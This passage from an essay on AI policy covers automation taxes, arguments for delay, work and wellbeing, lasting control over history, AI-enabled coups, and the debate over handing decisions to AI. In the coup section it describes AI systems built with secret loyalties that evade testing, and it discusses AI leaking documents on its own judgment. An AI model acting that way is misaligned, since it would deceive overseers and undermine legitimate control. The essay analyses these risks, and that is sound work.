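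In the baseline estimate, the best tax rates would be 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital, such as machines. Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. Welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption. The result depends on how much less people save when the government taxes their savings. In much of the earlier theory, which assumes that governments can build up assets of their own, the best long-run tax on capital is zero.

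A second option is a tax on automation alone. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that if other taxes stayed as they were, the best rate would be 10.15%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. The tax works because it discourages so-so automation, where machines are barely cheaper than people, so society gives up almost nothing by leaving those tasks to workers.

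US policy has since gone the other way. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a summary of the 2020 paper, lists reducing bonus depreciation as one of the main remedies. Bonus depreciation lets businesses deduct much of an investment's cost immediately. In 2025 Congress instead made a full immediate deduction permanent for equipment and software. The table gives corporate rates before and after the change, from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Each rate is the share of the return on a new investment that goes to taxes over the investment's life, and a negative rate is a subsidy.

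| Corporate investment | Earlier 2025 rules | 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

These rates and those in the 2020 paper come from different methods, so the two sets don't form one series. The direction is clear, but the Congressional Research Service expects the act to have a small effect. It estimates that the act lowered the cost of using business capital by 2.3%, which would raise investment by about 1.4%. Many firms also rent AI by the month and could already deduct the whole fee at once, as they do with wages. The deeper subsidy for research may matter more, because it goes to the companies that develop AI.

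Equal taxes would not hold back automation for long if machines keep getting cheaper. In the example, they would delay it only until the machine's cost fell from 119 to 100. That takes about three and a half years if the cost falls by 5% a year, and about nine months at 20% a year. If AI gets 4.5 times cheaper each year, which is the Google DeepMind estimate for chips and algorithms combined, the delay is six weeks.

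Tax reform can therefore prevent some wasteful automation, but it can't do much about AI that is far cheaper than people. However, forgoing so-so automation hardly weakens a country, so competition puts little pressure on countries to adopt it.

### What officials would have to know

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* argues that if inventors can't foresee the best uses of their own technology, officials can't either, and might block those uses by accident. Its example is the laser. Theodore Maiman, who built the first one, told the *New York Times* in 1964 that it was "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now read barcodes, carry telephone calls and cut tissue in surgery.

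The same difficulty arises with so-so automation. To identify it in advance, an official would have to predict whether workers will use a tool or lose their jobs to it, how much it will save, and whether the savings will create jobs at the firm, its suppliers or its customers. They would also have to guess which later inventions will depend on it. The Economic Innovation Group's best example is the mechanical switch that AT&T used to replace telephone operators. Operating was one of the most common jobs for American women, and years later many of those replaced were out of work or in lower-paid jobs. But the young women who came after them found other work without a significant fall in wages, and the switches led to modern digital networks. The group concludes that governments should help the workers who lose their jobs and leave the technology alone.

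Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's own examples support part of this objection. They praise Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that gives cleaners instructions and checks their finished work by camera, but not the app Amazon uses to assign, monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology and differ mainly in what their makers intend, and they can't say whether employers will end up using the first like the second. If they can't tell, a tax inspector is unlikely to. And if a label such as "pro-worker" brought a subsidy, software companies of all kinds would apply for it.

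Some of their proposals need much less foresight than others, though.

| Policy | What officials would have to know |
|---|---|
| Equal taxes on hiring and on equipment or software | The present tax rates |
| Buying AI for public schools and hospitals | Whether it helps pupils and patients |
| Grants for research on how people and AI work together | Which projects are promising |
| A tax on automation alone | Which tasks people could do almost as cheaply as machines |

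The objection that officials cannot know enough is decisive against trying to rate each new AI product by its effect on jobs, and strong against a tax on automation alone. It has little force against taxing labor and machines at equal rates, because each firm then chooses for itself between a worker and a machine, and officials don't need to tell good automation from bad.

### Arguments for waiting

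Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries less about officials' ignorance than about how long its effects last. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what companies and agencies do next and become hard to undo. For example, rules that apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power might suit today's systems but not later ones. They might also discourage the open release of models. Open models could later keep a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, or they might turn out to be a terrible idea. Ball says he doesn't know which, and thinks nobody can govern the technology ambitiously until such things are clearer.

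He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, and fears that people could lose much of their role in the economy even as GDP grows rapidly. He recommends small steps that would be useful in many futures. He opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, partly because new reasoning models had impressed him. His waiting was sensible, and it worked because he was watching for evidence and changed his position within about a year, which legislatures seldom do.

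The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). He expects many competing suppliers to improve AI gradually and people to deal with most problems as they appear. Competition limits how much employers and landlords can exploit people, and he thinks it will also limit AI systems in those roles. Liability insurance can cover much of the remaining harm. People have usually learned to control systems by studying the details of how they work, so he would rather invest money now and spend it on research into AI control later. At a 5% annual return, a dollar grows to about $2.65 in twenty years, and researchers would by then have real systems to study.

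Hanson's argument holds for problems that people can still fix when they appear, but not where the Collingridge dilemma applies, because the extra money can't restore the chance to change a technology early. He also assumes that AI's abilities will not grow faster than customers can put them to use, but in 2025 OpenAI was already describing an immense gap between AI's abilities and customers' use of them.

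Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share his expectation of gradual change but want governments to do more. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still call "normal". Companies need time to turn a new ability into products, reorganize their work around it and satisfy regulators. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to come "over decades". That pace would leave time to adapt, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

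They apply this mainly to misuse of AI, which can happen before AI is widely adopted, since a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that governments should help hospitals, schools and power grids find their security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting access to powerful AI would gain only a few months, because rivals and openly released models catch up quickly. To enforce such limits for longer, governments would need licensing and continuing authority over what companies release. That would concentrate power in the state and keep useful tools from everyone else.

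*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike those of any earlier technology. But resilience would be useful in that case too. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise themselves, is that resilience requires many agencies to spend money and cooperate, and the US government is bad at this.

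### No neutral starting point

Advocates of steering reply that governments can't avoid it, because taxes, grants and public purchasing already favor some technologies over others. Until recently, the US government paid for about a fifth of the country's research. Public insurance programs cover 43% of its health spending. In 2009, when about 10% of US hospitals had electronic records, a new law offered hospitals payments for adopting them and threatened penalties for failing to. Within a decade nearly all hospitals had them. Subsidies can also create a good substitute where none existed, as Drago argues they did for renewable energy.

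The Economic Innovation Group accepts that research grants shape innovation, but it considers them crucially different from policies to redirect automation because nobody who reviews a grant application asks how the invention will affect the demand for labor. This is a fair account of what officials intend, but their intent doesn't change the effects of their policies. For example, a tax deduction makes a machine cheaper than a worker even if nobody in Congress thought about jobs.

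The case for waiting has the same weakness. A government that postpones all new decisions about automation keeps its current tax rules, which in the US include a permanent deduction that Congress adopted in 2025. Firms will plan around that deduction and lobby to keep it, creating the path dependence that Ball fears from regulation.

None of this proves that new steering would be wise. The health records law succeeded in spreading the technology, but doctors complained for years about the extra desk work, and systems from different suppliers exchanged records poorly. A government can steer effectively and still lock in a mediocre design. This danger grows with the strength of the steering and is greatest if the steering could become permanent. The best-supported reform is therefore the least ambitious, which is to stop taxing work so much more heavily than the machines that replace it.

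### Losing work and choosing to leave it

Even well-chosen policies would leave some people without work, and how they fare depends on more than money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on five groups of people who don't work or don't need to: the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of Gulf states with secure government jobs, and people who depend on a spouse's income. Its four authors, all at Google DeepMind, gave priority to studies that followed people for years and to studies of events, such as factory closures, that affect people more or less at random. They chose and interpreted the studies by judgment, without a fixed protocol.

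People who lose their jobs usually suffer more than the lost income explains. In a Danish study of factory closures, displaced workers' death rate was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later, although Denmark has a strong welfare system. Unemployed people become less satisfied with their lives as a whole, though their day-to-day mood is often about the same as that of people in work because they have more free time.

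Retirees also lack paid work, yet more than 90% of them in large US surveys are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing barely changed for about 70%, and for about 25% it dipped and then recovered. But 20–30% of retirees feel they were forced out, and they do markedly worse than those who chose to retire, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Mothers' wellbeing likewise depends more on whether they have the arrangement they want than on whether they have a job.

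Chan and colleagues conclude that choice is one of the main influences on how people fare without work. The evidence is good but not conclusive, since people who can choose when to retire may differ from others in ways that researchers didn't measure. Social expectations also matter. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age and officially became retirees, their life satisfaction rose, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In Britain, unemployment hurt people less if their partner or many others in their region were also out of work.

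If AI eventually replaced nearly everyone, the shame of having no job might fade. But while it has replaced only some people, they would feel that shame in full, and those still working might feel less secure. Chan and colleagues doubt that a universal basic income would be enough, because money doesn't replace the status, routine and purpose that a job provides. This is plausible, but they inferred it without including the trials of basic income. Some of what people lose may be fairly easy to replace, since studies of older adults find benefits from as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week.

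Studies of lottery winners in the US and Sweden suggest that most people would keep some work if they could. Between 85% and 89% of the winners kept working, and many used the money to take time off or work shorter hours. But they had jobs to keep, and full automation might not leave any.

If choice matters this much, the speed of automation matters too. Suppose people in an occupation work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, so 2.5% of them retire each year. If employers stop hiring, the occupation shrinks by half in 20 years without anyone losing a job. If employers want to halve it in five years, only 12.5% of the original workforce will retire in that time, and another 37.5% must leave for other reasons, many of them against their will. Young people would have to find different careers in both cases, but those who would once have become telephone operators found other work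 much more easily than the operators themselves did. A slower transition would therefore spare people harm even if the same jobs were eventually automated.

People also need to keep some choice after they stop working. Women's standard of living falls by 45% on average when they divorce after 50, compared with 21% for men, largely because many women gave up years of paid work to raise children. Citizens of the Gulf states did well from secure government jobs while oil prices were high. When prices fell in the 2010s and governments cut subsidies, some citizens protested, and the authorities often responded with repression. An income that a government can withdraw leaves people exposed in the same way, particularly if the government no longer needs their work.

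## Lasting deliberate control over history: the "Choice Transition" and its dangers

To protect people's incomes and choices for generations, somebody would have to look decades ahead and have the power to act on what they saw. In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas argue that nobody has yet managed this for the whole world, but that somebody probably will, perhaps soon and with AI's help. Whoever does might control the course of history permanently. Douglas also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, which describes nearly the opposite outcome, in which people gradually lose influence over events.

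### From blind forces to deliberate steering

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ask what best explains the world at different times. Ten billion years ago it was physics, as galaxies formed and exploding stars made heavy metals. Ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, when people were taking up farming, it was the spread of culture. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without foresight, and even early culture developed mostly without it. People made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria, because they copied whatever seemed to work.

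People can plan well on a modest scale. They put up buildings, and they eradicated smallpox. But few people in the 1870s would have wanted their great-great-grandchildren to face nuclear weapons and climate change. Some large-scale attempts to steer history, such as the US constitution and the campaign against slavery, had lasting effects, but they also had important consequences that nobody expected. Much of the rest of history results from markets and rivalries. Factory farming, for example, which many people find repugnant, grew out of many people's separate decisions to buy meat.

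A Choice Transition would happen if deliberate steering became strong enough to determine which new forces arise and how much influence they gain. The steering group would not need to control everything, but it would have to anticipate rivals and understand the changes within itself. Unlike evolution, which could not foresee that culture would overtake it, a group with enough foresight could see successors coming and allow only those it approved of.

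Such control might last if a regime uses its power to remove threats to itself. For example, a regime with a constant 10% chance of losing power each century has about a 35% chance of surviving for a thousand years and a 12% chance of surviving for two thousand, and it is certain to fall eventually. If it instead removes threats so that the risk halves every century, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

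One reader of the essay doubts that anyone could keep lowering the risk in this way. The steering group would have to control every kind of competition forever, including competition within its own decision-making. Learning also involves trying variations and keeping what works, so new forces could emerge in any society that still wanted to get better at something. This is a good objection to the claim that control could last forever, but a weaker one to the claim that it could last a very long time. Even if the risk stopped falling at 1% per century, the regime would have an even chance of lasting almost 7,000 years.

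### Three conditions, and how AI affects them

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect a Choice Transition if some powerful person, group or AI system can see far enough ahead to understand and shape new forces, cares a good deal about the long term, and has members who can coordinate to do what they think best. Although nobody meets all three conditions at a global scale today, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a transition is very likely at some point. They call this a best guess and accept that the world's complexity might grow faster than anyone's foresight improves.

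Many people with different values could steer together without a single ruler if they could anticipate serious trouble and agree to avoid it, while making most decisions separately. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that a liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate could do this. At a minimum, its people would have to avoid outcomes that none of them want, such as an arms race. But a world dictator who never thought past the next year would not have brought about a Choice Transition.

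They describe six ways in which AI could matter.

| What AI could do | How | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Improve foresight | Show people the long-run effects of their plans | Easier for whoever has the best systems |
| Improve coordination | Negotiate, inspect and enforce agreements | Easier for groups |
| Steer by itself | AI agents act alone or in organizations that mix human and AI judgment | May take it out of human hands |
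| Centralize power | Workers lose leverage, and a leader no longer needs deputies | Easier for a few people |
| Strengthen competition | AI-run firms pursue narrow goals very efficiently | Harder for everyone |
| Speed up research | AI makes discoveries, including in AI itself | Leaves less time to influence who steers |

The coordination tools are the most original of these. Two companies might each reveal their secrets to an AI negotiator that worked out a fair deal, told them only the terms and was then deleted. An AI inspector could confirm that a laboratory was keeping a promise without passing on anything else it saw. Paliskara and colleagues' experiment with separate agents showed that such tools would not work automatically.

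Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition could complete the transition before any one person or company could seize control. They think this is probably impossible now but could become possible later, so they favor developing AI for foresight and coordination early. But both would also help a small group that wanted to rule everyone else.

### Locking in mistakes

C. S. Lewis described the main danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Every generation shapes the next through its schools and laws, but also rebels against what it inherited. Lewis imagined one generation becoming so good at eugenics and psychology that its successors could not rebel. He called the few people in charge "the Conditioners". Later generations might own wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, because the Conditioners would have decided in advance how they would use those machines.

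Lewis believed that the Conditioners would not be free either. They would see morality as something they had manufactured for other people, so it could no longer guide their own decisions, and they would fall back on whatever impulses they happened to have. He concluded that humanity's conquest of nature would end with humanity ruled by these natural impulses.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that people can care deeply about their values without believing that they exist independently of human minds. He also argues that influencing future people need not be tyranny, because that depends on how one does it. A parent who teaches a child to read changes the child's future without doing what a Conditioner does. A group could also prevent arms races without deciding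 what its grandchildren should believe.

Carlsmith worries about what happens when people trust nothing they don't control. He borrows the Chinese terms *yang*, for actively imposing one's will on the world, and *yin*, for receiving and letting be. Many people who fear AI argue that even a small error in an AI system's values could be disastrous, because a very powerful system would pursue those values to extremes. Carlsmith points out that the same argument applies to people. If two decent people's values differ slightly, each has a reason to fear a future the other controls, and so to try to take control first. He sees this as a reason to be wary of the argument and to value tolerance and respect for boundaries.

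Whether lock-in is worse than leaving values open depends on how values change. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a society's present values contain some serious mistake, as past societies' acceptance of slavery did. If the society locks its values in, the chance remains 30%. If it leaves them open, it might have a 25% chance per generation of correcting such a mistake, and some chance *r* of abandoning a good value and making a mistake of the same kind. In the long run, the chance that it is in error is

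*r* / (*r* + 0.25)

This is about 7% if *r* is 2%, but 37.5% if *r* is 15%. Openness is better if *r* is below about 11%. People who think that moral change has mostly been progress should therefore fear lock-in, and people who think it has mostly been drift have some reason to want it. But the calculation makes lock-in look better than it is, because it assumes that the values of whoever takes control are no worse than everyone else's.

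### Seizing power with AI

People who are willing to take sole control of a country are unlikely to be a fair sample of its population. Until now they have needed a great deal of help. Soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate, as the Shah's army did in 1979. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI could remove this obstacle in their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarizes three dangers they identify:

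- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of government could deploy AI systems that obey the leader personally instead of the law or the institution they serve.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody who helps to build an AI system could give it a hidden allegiance that tests fail to detect, and the government might then install it in its own armed forces.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep for itself the systems best at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

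Forethought recommends rules that require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, together with testing and security measures that bind even a company's senior executives. It also wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. This protects a country only if each supplier's systems can do limited damage. Suppose that each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its systems. If plotters need all three systems, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1%. If any one system could seize power alone, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27%, so buying from a single supplier, with its 10% risk, would be safer.

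People with good intentions can also concentrate power. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares an openly nationalistic argument for racing ahead in AI with the argument for letting a careful company build up a lead and use it to improve safety. Buterin thinks the two plans are basically the same in practice, since in both a group that considers itself good gains power before anyone worse can. He is right that rivals could all reason this way. They would then race one another, although most of them must be wrong about being the best group to win.

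### When competition leaves no room for steering

A world with nobody in charge has its own danger. Today a company can spend money on its owners' or employees' values and still survive, because its rivals can't expand overnight and are also run by people with consciences. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas fear that AI-run rivals would have neither limit. Markets, politics and the spread of ideas could then reward efficiency and growth so strongly that anyone who cared about something else would lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar outcome in economies and states that stop depending on people.

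When growth is faster, a firm that spends money on values other than growth falls further behind its rivals. Suppose two firms start out equal, and one reinvests all the money it can while the other spends a fifth of that money on something other than growth. If the first grows 10% a year, the second grows 8%, and after twenty years it is still 69% as large as its rival. If AI lets the first double every year, the second, still spending a fifth, grows 80% a year and is only 12% as large after twenty years.

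Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that competition would prevent a Choice Transition forever. Most of the competing systems would probably still act for somebody, and their owners could eventually agree to limit the competition. But if too many systems escaped oversight, there might be nobody left to make that agreement. Competition would also affect who had enough power to take part in the agreement. If it had eliminated everyone with scruples, the survivors might be the worst people to hold lasting control.

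### Measures that reduce one danger and increase another

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, examines this conflict in the July essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). He imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and asks how. The remedy for some of his scenarios is more control over AI, and for others it is spreading AI more widely, so a remedy for one can make another more likely.

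| Measure | Danger it reduces | Danger it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the best models for governments and trusted firms | Terrorism and other misuse | Rule by a small group |
| Give everyone access to strong models | Rule by a small group | Misuse, especially in biology |
| Pause the training of new models | AI that nobody knows how to make safe | The leading companies stay in the lead, and inspectors gain intrusive powers |
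| Build AI that acts against illegitimate power grabs | Coups | AI systems make political decisions |

Barak's position in the last row partly conflicts with the view that AI should guard against coups through its own good character. He is glad that Edward Snowden revealed secret US surveillance programs, but he would not want an AI system to leak classified documents on its own judgment. The system would also know too little, because it may see only its assigned task inside a secure facility, while a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbor. An AI system asked to sort a list of names might be unable to tell whether the list was for paying people or for arresting them in a political purge.

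He would rather use AI for oversight, giving courts, legislatures and journalists strong systems to help them watch the government. An AI auditor could read far more secret material than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. This seems a better use of AI than hoping for heroism. But the auditor protects the public only if it reports to somebody the government can't dismiss, so it can strengthen existing independent institutions but not replace them.

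In one of Barak's scenarios, a protective measure quickly backfires, though each step is taken for an understandable reason. People blame AI for job losses, and their anger slows the building of data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their best-paying customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release, which leaves the most advanced systems in use only inside AI companies and security agencies. China responds with its own secret program, and each side fears the other until one believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

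Barak concludes that restrictions should be narrow and address "specific measurable risks". His employer earns money by releasing models widely, though that doesn't make him wrong. His rule works better for some dangers than for others, because governments can measure whether a model helps people make a virus but can't easily measure how close a country is to losing its democracy. The Collingridge dilemma suggests that clear evidence of the latter may come too late. The rule also applies to his own side of the argument, since the power a restriction would concentrate is hard to measure in advance too.

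### Keeping options open

Forethought proposes delaying decisions that would be hard to reverse, as a middle course between seizing control of the future and leaving it to competition. Its simplest idea is to put expiry dates on major new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to renegotiate them after five years and brought permanent ones into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

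An expiry date gives people a chance to change their minds, but they may not take it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Forethought also wants to delay the large-scale use of resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth, so a country or company that captured even a little of it could outgrow every rival without using force. A rule against large-scale use could take effect only when, for example, the space economy reached 1% of the size of the earth's. Countries might agree to such a rule now, while hardly anybody expects to lose by it.

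Slowing the intelligence explosion would delay many hard decisions at once. Forethought suggests that one country or coalition could build a long lead and use it to go slowly, or that several countries could develop AGI in a joint project. It acknowledges that either could create a single, extremely powerful organization and make autocracy more likely. It therefore prefers versions that divide power among companies in the leading country or among the democracies in a coalition.

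Keeping options open may require the control it is meant to prevent. Expiry dates need little more than a legislature that obeys its own laws. But to keep *everyone* from closing off the future, somebody must be able to stop any country or company that tries. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see the same problem, since avoiding a Choice Transition would take some deliberate steering.

Countries have sometimes worked together to keep options open without a powerful enforcer. In 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which set aside their territorial disputes and has kept armies off the continent ever since. However, nobody could have gained much by breaking it, because mining the minerals under Antarctica's ice would be extremely expensive. By contrast, a country that secretly broke an agreement to slow AI might gain a great deal.

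Forethought replies that most leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, and that spies would soon discover violations, so each side could respond if the other cheated. It adds that each side would lose very little by sharing the benefits, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous fortune is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

How well this works depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one side keeps to the agreement and takes a month to notice that the other has broken it. If the cheating side's AI doubles in capability every six months, it will be 12% ahead by then, a gap the other side can probably close. If it doubles every month, it will be twice as capable. Countries therefore have a much better chance of keeping such an agreement if they make it before progress becomes very fast. After that, they might need inspectors with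 sweeping powers, and keeping options open would come close to the strong control it was supposed to avoid.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

These arguments mostly assume that people want to stay in charge. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. The reasoning is that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, more people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which people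 should prefer once the statistics show that they are safer.

Mills connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

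His rivals sounded firmer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, had already criticized the industry's "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said that people in the industry accept that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

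Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if autocrats governed more efficiently.

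Amodei's main point was that Axios had confused governing with completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had a "mixed" view on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from beginning to end (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases, but would accept limits where automation destroyed jobs too quickly or where AI built its successors with too little supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

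The stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Earlier that month, Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro. The companies are competitors, and Anthropic had gone public just the week before. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that those remarks, and more explicit ones by other Anthropic leaders, make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. Most of the remarks that Axios quoted concern particular tasks, which fits the distinction Amodei drew. The remark that fits it least well comes from a 2024 essay, where he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources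 according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people.

Some people openly defend letting AI govern. Scott Alexander has written that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI had good values, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this passage and asks how anyone could confirm that an AI had such values. She also asks what democracy would mean in that world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. This objection about democracy and consent holds even if the AI is perfectly benevolent, and it is close to Lewis's complaint about the Conditioners. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, extends it to Amodei's own position, because nobody voted for companies to replace people's work with machines either.

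Amodei's distinction is useful, but the kind of decision doesn't determine which category it belongs in. Suppose a hospital lets AI choose patients' drug doses and keeps pharmacists who can check and overrule it. The hospital has delegated a task. If every hospital does the same and universities stop training pharmacists, nobody can take the decision back, even though no one voted to let AI govern medicine. A legislature that let software set interest rates for one year, under a law that lapsed unless it voted again, would keep more control over the economy than those patients had over their doses. Writing software is a similar case. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Each program may be a task, but together the programs help determine what the next AI system will be like, which is presumably why Amodei would accept limits there.

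Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence, because every other plan he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. In a newer proposal, Barak suggests that people could keep control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them too weak to be dangerous. Mowshowitz replies that this would work only if somebody also capped the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement such a cap.

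## Bostrom's calculation of when to hurry and when to pause

Anyone who wants to cap the rate of AI progress has to decide how slow it should be, and waiting has downsides too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a wait would be worth those downsides. His answer surprised many readers because he is known partly for warning that AI could end humanity. He finds that people now alive would often be best off if developers reached superintelligent capability quickly and then paused briefly before using it.

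Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation might kill the patient that day, but without it, a small daily risk adds up until the patient dies anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

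Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He also sets aside what he calls arcane questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He writes that his results alone don't support any particular policy.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life when

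(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The exact figure hardly affects the result, since 50 years would still give a threshold of 96%. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

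The threshold depends much more on what people gain, who gains it and how much they care about the distant future. The first three rows below are Bostrom's own figures, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Assumption | Launching beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years for everyone | 97% |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 99% |
| Only 20 extra years for everyone | 33% |
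| 1,400 years for one person in ten, no change for the rest | 77% |
| 1,400 years for one person in a hundred, no change for the rest | 25% |
| 1,400 years for everyone, but each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |

In the forum discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers asked who would have access to the treatment, and one suggested that only billionaires might get it. Another pointed out that the calculation leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom told a third reader that the 97% figure means only that life expectancy would rise, not that a risk that high is acceptable, and that the simple model ignores much else that matters.

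### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that a fraction *m* of people die each year and that the risk at launch is now *p*. As a simplification, ignore the life people live while waiting, which is short next to 1,400 years. Another year's wait then costs those who die in it their chance of a very long life, a loss of *m* × (1 − *p*). In return, the launch becomes safer. Waiting pays as long as

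yearly fall in risk > *m* × (1 − *p*)

Bostrom uses a mortality rate of 2.5% a year (1/40). If the risk is 20%, it must therefore fall by more than 2.5% × 80% = 2 percentage points a year for waiting to be worthwhile. His full formula also includes the years people live while waiting, which lowers the threshold to 1.9 points.

The next table shows the best delay in his full model. A cut of 10% a year removes 10% of the remaining risk, so a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

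| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

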